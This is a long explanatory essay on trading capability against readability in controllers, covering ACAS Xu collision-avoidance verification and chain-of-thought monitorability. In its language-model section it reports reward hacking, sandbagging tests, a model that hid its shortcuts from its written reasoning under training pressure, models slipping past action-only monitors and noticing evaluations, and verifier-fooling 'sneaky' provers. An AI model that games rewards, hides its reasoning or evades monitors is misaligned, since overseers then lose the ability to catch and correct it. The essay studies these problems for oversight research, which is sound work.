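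Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method counts how often a running policy visits each branch of its tree, removes the least visited branches, and reruns the policy. If the reward falls too far, it puts the branches back. This reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without reducing the reward. Smaller trees were not always worse. For one version of the lunar lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward, one with 116 earned 52%, and one with 32 earned 78%.

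In a safety system, the method could remove the response to an emergency. A branch that handles blocked pipes would be among the least visited in the plant's tree, and if no pipe was blocked during the test runs, removing it would not lower the reward. Someone reading the short, readable policy that remained might notice the omission, which is harder with a network, but only if they thought of blocked pipes.

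All of these comparisons used simulators, so they do not show how either kind of policy would perform with worn valves and drifting sensors.

### A two-gigabyte table for avoiding collisions

Engineers have examined one learned controller, ACAS Xu, in much more detail. It keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with others. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers described how aircraft move, set penalties for near-collisions and needless alerts, and had a computer work out a score for every advisory in every situation, rather than writing these decisions as rules.

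*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a collision-avoidance table of 600 million scores. The table covers 120 million combinations of seven quantities, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. Even after heavy thinning, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified aircraft computers, which would need a table under about 120 megabytes. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

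Decision trees were more readable than neural networks but matched the table less closely. Trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations, compared with 2% for a single 2.4-megabyte network. That network was slow, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, totalling about 3 megabytes. Each covered one previous advisory and one range of times until the two aircraft would be at the same height.

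In simulation, the first set of 45 networks had about a quarter more near-collisions than the table. The researchers found an abrupt jump in the table's scores that the networks reproduced badly. They removed the jump from the training data and made training closer to the way the table is used in flight. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. The networks gave slightly fewer alerts than the table but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

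Agreement was much lower in the situations that matter most, where the table advises a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% where it was a turn. Some of this disagreement may arise because the networks had probably learned from a different version of the tables, as those in this comparison have nearly four times as many points as the one Julian and colleagues described. Choosing a weak turn where the table has a strong one also would not necessarily cause a collision.

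Boniol and colleagues also showed that the aircraft may not have needed networks. They used binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that store repeated parts only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory in the tables exactly and take up about 12 megabytes in total. However, they leave out the scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders. They also run to about 1.5 million lines of code, which is too much for a person to read in full, although a computer can analyze it exactly.

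### What Reluplex checked

Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, but Reluplex, a program introduced by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), can prove statements about every input in a given range. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we know which units are on (passing on their numbers), the network reduces to linear equations that the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex puts off choosing whether a unit is on or off for as long as it can, and it often had to choose for only about a tenth of the units before the rest were determined.

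Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tried. Another was that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, after more than four days of computing in total. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table. The developers planned to correct this inconsistency by retraining.

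Such properties are hard to write. For example, thirty-five networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Reluplex stops at the first violation it finds, so it doesn't measure how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) found that one network broke the rule on at least 2.35% of the inputs the rule covers.

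The original tables violate some of the properties too. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on exact copies of the tables, four failed in at least one of the five. One of the four, which Reluplex had proved for a network, requires the controller to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A proof can't determine whether the table is wrong in those situations or the engineers who wrote the properties were mistaken about what a good controller should do.

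Aircraft could still collide even if all ten properties held, because each property concerns a single advisory and the system gives a new one every second while both aircraft move. A right turn may be sensible now but lead to a position from which no later advisory can prevent a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore call such properties "only sanity checks". A proof of safety has to be closed-loop, meaning that it accounts for how each advisory affects the aircraft's movement and how the aircraft's new position affects the next advisory. Single-output checks remain useful for comparing tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the same ten properties.

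### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

The program searches backward from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. Suppose the last advisory before one of these was a strong right turn. The program calculates where both aircraft must have been a second earlier and runs the network on that position. If the network would have advised something else, this history could not have happened, and the program discards it. If the network would have advised a strong right turn, the program goes back another second. It continues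 until it has ruled out every history or traced one back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. A history traced back that far means that two aircraft could have met normally and nearly collided.

There are infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran "quantized" the system by rounding its readings to a grid before passing them to the network. They began with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. Rounding changes the controller slightly, so the program replays any near-collision it finds on the original networks. If the original networks avoid it, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

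The search usually found a real failure of the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four of these failures in detail, giving speeds in feet per second.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the slow aircraft cannot get clear in time |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advised turn takes it back |
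| 964 | 1,198 | The system goes on advising a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the intruder |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near-collision |

In the fourth example, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The system measures direction from −180 to 180 degrees, so a slight movement across the line directly behind the aircraft makes the network's input jump from one end of the scale to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision. A programmer who knew about it could have corrected for it in a line or two of code, but nothing in the network's weights would have drawn attention to it.

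They then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. When the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program ruled out every near-collision after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This guarantee applies to the quantized version, not to the original networks. It did not hold between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the range that the third example in the table comes from.

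Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each under the same ideal conditions. When both aircraft were at the same height, batches averaged about 17 near-collisions, nearly all involving a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. By the 3/n rule, a tester with one clean batch could correctly claim a failure rate below two in a million without knowing that the third example existed.

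### What the collisions prove about the networks

The networks matched the table on average but sometimes turned an aircraft back towards danger, which the average did not show. Designers usually judge such a system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure by preventing many near-collisions, even if it causes a few new ones.

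The case is weaker evidence that replacing the table made flying more dangerous. Bak and Tran did not run their search on the table, which may have similar faults. The table would probably fail in the first example too, since even a turn at the edge of the system's range came too late. In three of the four examples, the intruder flies at close to the speed of sound or faster, which few aircraft do. The fourth is more worrying because its intruder flies at an ordinary 266 miles per hour. The networks were also an early prototype, and their developers could have retrained them on the failures.

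The case also can't show what a readable controller would have done, because engineers replaced one system that nobody could grasp as a whole with another. A person can look up any one of the table's 600 million numbers, but the table contains no rules that explain why a turn is right.

Researchers found the faults even though the networks are opaque. The backward search runs the networks without interpreting their weights, so it would work on any controller with few inputs, however opaque. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs each. The number of combinations to check grows so fast with the number of inputs that the same search would be infeasible for a controller that works from camera images.

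### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can back it up with a simpler, verified one. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks the system's state and switches to the simple controller if the state gets close to the edge of a safe region. (Simplex is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex.) The guard described earlier, which overrides single actions, works on a similar principle, but Simplex also requires the switch to happen early enough for the backup to recover.

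Suppose the plant's vessel bursts at 10 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, valve 12 takes two seconds to open, and the monitor reads the pressure once a second. The pressure could rise by 0.5 bar before the next reading and by another 1 bar while the valve opens. The backup must therefore take over by 8.5 bar, and the old rule's limit of 8 bar leaves a small margin. If the network could save energy by running the vessel at 9 bar, the plant would have to give up that saving. More performance is lost if the valve is slower or the engineers are less certain about the pressure.

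A backup can also use up much of the storage that the network saved. Boniol and colleagues describe a "safety net" for ACAS Xu, which keeps the parts of the table where the network is unreliable and uses them in place of the network's advice. This raises the storage for one table from about 0.5 megabytes to at least 65. The table also violates some of the ten properties, so falling back on it guarantees the table's behaviour but not safety.

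Proving a network safe without a backup can have a price as well. Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs. One gives turning advice and the other advice to climb or descend. They divided all possible encounters into small cells, used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks might give in each cell, and tracked which cells the aircraft could reach next. For the turning system, with fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, this took 227 hours of processor time and proved that the aircraft would always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. (Bak and Tran's search later proved a quantized version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute.)

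The proof failed if the aircraft could turn even slightly faster or slower than advised. To restore it for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, Julian and Kochenderfer had to retrain the networks to give more alerts. Pilots may learn to ignore a system that alerts too often. In the climbing system, if the pilot took three seconds to respond, the advice could keep switching between climbing and descending until the aircraft met. Adding a simple rule to prevent repeated reversals fixed this. With position errors of up to 5%, the turning system could not be proved safe without further changes.

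### Where nobody can write the safe limits

Simplex needs a boundary that engineers can define and sensors can measure, such as the pressure limit of a plant's vessel or, for some aircraft, the edge of permitted airspace. In collision avoidance, the boundary depends on what the other pilot does. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the aircraft, because such an intruder could chase it into a collision. Engineers therefore have to assume that the intruder behaves reasonably, and the guarantee holds only if it does.

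A car that relies on cameras has a harder problem. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is a clear rule, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The monitor would need a vision system to apply the rule, so it would again depend on learned perception. A separate radar can help with large obstacles. Many driver-assistance systems instead rely on the driver as a backup, but the driver may not be paying attention. Braking is the obvious backup, but it can cause an accident on a motorway.

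### Putting a limit on the probability of failure

Engineers who cannot rule out every failure may still be able to show that failures are improbable. A method that only checks whether a collision is possible rejects a controller even if the collision requires a very unlikely series of events. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network gives an unsafe output, and tests it on the ACAS Xu networks. Like Reluplex, the method analyzes one output at a time.

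Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, extend the idea to the closed loop. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They too divide the possible states into cells and use a verification tool to find which actions the network might take in each. They then calculate an upper limit P(c) on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from cell c:

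P(c) = the largest value, over all actions a possible in c, of Σ T(c′ | c, a) × P(c′).

T(c′ | c, a) is the probability that action a leads from cell c to cell c′, and the sum is over every possible next cell. If different points in c lead to different cells, the method uses the most dangerous of those cells.

In their illustration, a robot crosses slippery ground with a pit in the middle. It moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Suppose the robot is next to the pit. P is 1 for the pit, 0.02 for the cell on the opposite side of the robot, and 0.05 for the cells to its left and right. If the robot chooses to move away from the pit, the limit for that action is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 12.4%. If the tool can't rule out that the network will choose to go left, the limit for that action is 14.2%,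 and the method must use the higher figure.

Engineers can reduce this pessimism by making the cells smaller, which requires more computing. The guarantee doesn't reduce the controller's performance unless the limit turns out too high and they have to make the controller more cautious. They need the probabilities in T, but not a safe boundary for a backup. For aircraft, this means knowing how often pilots turn, climb or respond late. A plant may have no records from which to estimate the probability of a rare event such as a blocked pipe.

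## Language models: what readable reasoning costs

The comparisons so far have been between a readable system and an opaque one that does the same job. Researchers can't make this comparison for the most capable language models, because no decision tree or additive model can write text, code and plans as they do. Rudin claims that readable models lose no accuracy, but makes an exception for language. Anyone who wants these abilities has to accept a black box, and can choose only how much of its work people can see. That depends on the model's size, how long it reasons before it answers, and how its developer trained it.

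Suppose the chemical plant uses a language model to plan repairs. The model receives the maintenance log, writes a page of reasoning and issues a work order that closes valve 12 on Tuesday. The safety engineer can't follow the billions of weights behind the order but can read the page. If the page mentions that the backup vent is out of service until Thursday, the engineer can stop the order. This section covers what the plant would have to give up to keep that page informative.

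### A scratchpad that people can read

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its network again for each one. Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. During training, developers reward the model when its final answer is right, so it learns to write whatever intermediate text tends to lead to right answers.

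Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this text gives overseers a rare opportunity to look for signs of intended misbehaviour. The paper's many authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Part of their argument is that, on a hard enough problem, some of the calculation must pass through the text. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. To multiply two ten-digit numbers, it has to write down partial results and read them back, much as a person does on paper. On an easier problem, the network could manage without the text and writes it only because training has made that habitual.

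Even on hard problems, the written reasoning is only partial evidence of what the model computes. The network does billions of multiplications between one token and the next, and the text records none of them. The model may also write a step that has no influence on its answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and they warn that changes in how developers build models could easily end the opportunity to monitor them by reading their reasoning.

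Written reasoning can fail an overseer because it omits relevant information or presents it in a form the overseer can't understand. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that many omissions are harmless. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, a reader who knows that fact can still follow the calculation. They therefore measure whether an overseer can predict the model's behaviour from the text, rather than whether the text is a complete record, which might be impossible to measure.

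### Scoring a monitor

The overseer in such tests is usually another language model, called a monitor, because no person could read the output of thousands of agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of how much a monitor can learn. In some, researchers add something to a question, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

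The score, called g-mean², multiplies two proportions:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it clears).

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating programs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every program catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest programs, so it scores 0.

In tests with hints, the metric adjusts for cases where the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose the model picks answer B 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint accounts for only 40 of those 60 percentage points. In a third of the cases where the model picks B with the hint, it would have picked B anyway, so a monitor can't fairly be expected to find the hint's influence there.

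In nearly every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is flattering the user.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI used these scores to estimate the tradeoff involved in keeping reasoning readable. Its researchers trained a family of models using amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of up to about 100, then trained them all further with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much it writes before answering. They then compared the monitorability of equally capable models, as measured by three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming.

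A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor because it did more of its work in written reasoning. But it needed more computation for each answer, since the longer reasoning used more than the smaller network saved. OpenAI calls this extra computation the "monitorability tax".

The tax can also be expressed as lost capability. In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of problems with brief reasoning, and a smaller one matches it but needs three times as much computing. With that much computing, the plant could instead let the large model reason for longer and solve 73%. The tax on using the smaller model is therefore the tripled computing or, if computing is held equal, 3 percentage points of capability. OpenAI describes the exchange for the real models as "slightly reduced capabilities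 for far more monitorability".

The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model's results differed noticeably from the rest. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar ones. The tax also excludes waiting time. An extra ten minutes is acceptable when planning repairs but too long for an operator who needs advice during an alarm.

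After a model has answered, an overseer can ask it whether it used the hint or did anything suspicious, and read the new reasoning that the question produces. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading the new reasoning helped more than reading only the model's reply. For occasional checks, this method takes less computing because only the inspected answers need additional reasoning.

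### Legible solutions and sparse networks

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), an earlier OpenAI experiment, tried to make the written solution itself easier to check, using school mathematics problems. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with little time to check them made nearly twice as many mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues then trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier trained on solutions from both and became harder to fool.

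During this training, people became better at checking the helpful model's solutions, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. This loss was much larger than the monitorability tax, although the two studies measured different things. Today's models solve school mathematics almost perfectly, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The sneaky model is still relevant, because people became worse at spotting its errors as training went on. Rewarding text for convincing a checker can therefore produce text that is convincing but wrong, and people's trust in fluent answers may add to the danger.

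Other researchers have tried to make the network itself readable instead of the text it produces. A normal language model is dense, meaning that nearly every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections. They then removed everything that a model didn't need for one simple task and examined the small circuit that was left.

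One of these tasks was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detected that there was a quotation mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. A later step copied the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. An engineer can follow this mechanism and predict what it will do with new text with more certainty than any chain of thought allows. In the terms used earlier, the circuit is decomposable and may even be simulatable.

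For equal capability, the circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth of the size of those in dense ones, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as comparable dense models. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Some of the extra computing is needed because chips are designed for dense networks, so better hardware might reduce it. At present, a readable network costs so much more than readable reasoning that developers of large models rely on the written reasoning.

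### Harder problems with nothing written down

Written reasoning is useful only as long as models need it to solve problems. Researchers can test whether they do by telling a model to answer without it and measuring how hard a problem the model can still solve. They measure difficulty by how long a person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

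In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it had been doubling every nine months. Fellows of MATS, a research training programme, estimated that it had doubled about once a year over six years, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at just over three minutes. They also found that GPT-5.5 could solve, without writing out any reasoning, problems that another model, o3-mini, needed more than 1,500 tokens to solve. Their median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

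In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and that forecast now looks much too low. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of Astra and other recent models. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested before reached at most about 6 minutes. That increase would have taken about 2.7 years at the rate in the MATS study and about two years at Greenblatt's rate.

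The minutes are estimates of how difficult the problems are, not of how long Astra took. They also come from competition mathematics, where a problem can have a short solution that is hard to find. A 40-minute repair plan, with a dozen facts to look up and compare, may be a different kind of work. The three studies also use different scales, so the 40 minutes can't simply be added to the MATS curve. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes is more informative, because one institute measured both on the same scale.

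OpenAI's own researchers have looked for the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long initial stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. If a model gives the N tokens that actually occur in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its perplexity is

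exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens each time. Lower is better. The study found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and asked all the leading developers to publish both figures.

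Some changes to a network's design had the same effect. According to a news report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times before choosing a token. Each pass adds computation that produces no text. If the report is correct, some of the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may come from this design rather than from better pretraining.

A model that can reason without writing may still write all its reasoning down, so these results alone don't prove that Astra is harder to monitor. But OpenAI tested that too, and found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to a passage from the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. According to 凤凰网, Google has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.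 UK AISI also found that recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

Experts had expected a decline of this kind. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on 25 interviews, described how oversight was likely to erode. In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

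### What training does to the text

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it can do. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut meant getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

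*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card reporting that the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61% less often over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end, the number it left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459. An overseer who counted these terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

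Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts. However, the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

Such accidents don't always do so much damage. OpenAI accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought and, after investigating, concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. How much harm a penalty does probably depends on how often it applies and how strongly it rewards models for leaving reasoning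 out of the chain of thought. OpenAI's stated policy, which Guan and colleagues repeat, is to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result has a better record. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined in 2025, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent decline late in one run, on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), to noise. They had asked each question 30 times with an instruction meant to cause sandbagging and 30 times without it, and had kept every question on which the instruction appeared to have an effect. An instruction with no effect will appear to have one on about half of the questions by chance, so the monitor was penalized for missing sandbagging that had never happened. Guan and colleagues now use some of the answers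 to select questions and the others to calculate the score. With this correction, too few questions remained in the later part of the run to give a score.

The evidence on how well models can control what their reasoning contains is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply. Larger models had more control, but control was lower with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models.

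These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the developer's tasks and rewards, and other evidence suggests it does. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models, even weaker ones, have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test did not exist yet. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

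Developers may instead be able to train models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that reading it removes much of the uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject a repair, its decision carries one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that makes the decision certain removes the whole bit, while irrelevant reasoning removes none. This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

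Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried the method on three models whose reasoning had been made less informative by other researchers' techniques, such as compressing it or training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. However, mutual information is an imperfect target, because reasoning that consists only of "I will close valve 12" is highly informative about the order to close it but doesn't reveal that the backup vent is out of service. These results also don't show whether the method would work on a model like Astra, which can do much of its reasoning before it writes anything.

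### Capability or training choices?

Developers would like the loss of visibility to come from avoidable mistakes, because they could then correct it without making their models less capable. Google's comparison of training runs is the clearest evidence that training choices matter. The same kind of model either kept mentioning shortcuts or stopped, depending on whether a penalty affected the text. Differences between companies' models suggest the same, as does the effect of letting a model reason for longer.

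But the growth of silent reasoning looks like a consequence of greater capability. Pretraining aims to make models better at predicting text, and no developer has shown how to do that without also making them better at solving hard problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI's 2025 experiment gives a plausible reason, which is that a larger network does more calculation for each token and so can complete more of a problem before it has to write anything down. This evidence is in some ways weaker than Google's, because perplexity improved over the same years as many other things and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ability to reason silently is only a proxy for monitorability. The company still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

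Training determines how much a model leaves out of its written reasoning, up to a limit set by its capability. When models could do only three minutes' work without writing it out, a careless training choice could hide only simple steps, because anything harder had to be written out. With Astra, a similar mistake might hide the equivalent of 40 minutes of a good student's work. Overseers then depend on Astra's habit of writing out steps that earlier models could only do in writing.

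This is also likely to raise the monitorability tax. A smaller model is easier to monitor because it has to write out more of its reasoning, and the tax was small when that model could match the larger one by reasoning a little longer. If the plant's alternative is a model several generations old, it may not catch up however long it reasons. No one appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison with models as capable as Astra.

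Some people would accept the loss. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer even as they become harder to monitor, and a model that rarely misbehaves needs less watching. But developers learn how often a model misbehaves partly by reading its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of episodes in one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, and if the model had not written down its suspicion, the testers might not have known to discount the result.

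The LessWrong post on Astra predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it. UK AISI is less pessimistic and still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. At the plant, a scheme that takes weeks of planning would probably still leave traces in the text, but a single badly chosen work order might not.

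Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report losses of this kind. Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on limits to capability, based partly on pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated. They would cross each limit only when they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A developer might therefore have to hold back a better model until its overseers caught up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss alone could slow the growth of silent reasoning, but it would not prevent a penalty like the one in Google's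 run from training a model to hide its shortcuts.

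## Experiments on people who supervise or use automated systems

Readable reasoning or an alarm protects the plant only if someone acts on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, and whether seeing how it works helps them know when to doubt it.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because people are fallible, and then rely on people to step in when the automation can't cope. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) sum up the irony in *Ironies of Generative AI*: the more advanced the system, the more important its human operator may be. But Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, and that automation leaves them to watch a machine, which they do poorly. Qadir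 and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, mention a similar effect among students. Those who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it.

Automation bias, which is closely related to the complacency described earlier, is the habit of using a machine's output in place of one's own observation. It leads to errors of omission and commission. A plant operator makes an omission error by missing a leak because the controller raised no alarm. The operator makes a commission error by closing a valve on the controller's advice even though a gauge in plain view shows it should stay open.

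Rare failures make both errors more likely because they give people little practice and little reward for checking. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check a valve setting. If the controller gets one setting in 100 wrong, the operator finds an error about every 50 minutes of checking and soon learns what errors look like. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, finding each error takes about 83 hours. Stopping the checks at that point may be sensible if the typical error wastes a little steam, but it is disastrous if the typical error bursts a vessel.

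Linda Skitka and colleagues tested the effect in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People who monitored the instruments unaided did better than people with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed some recommendations that the other instruments contradicted. Qadir and Mumtaz give rates of 55% for omission errors and nearly 100% for commission errors in research of this kind, but these figures may come from a separate study of pilots. Even if they are accurate, they cover only the few occasions when the aid was wrong, so the overall error rates would be much lower.

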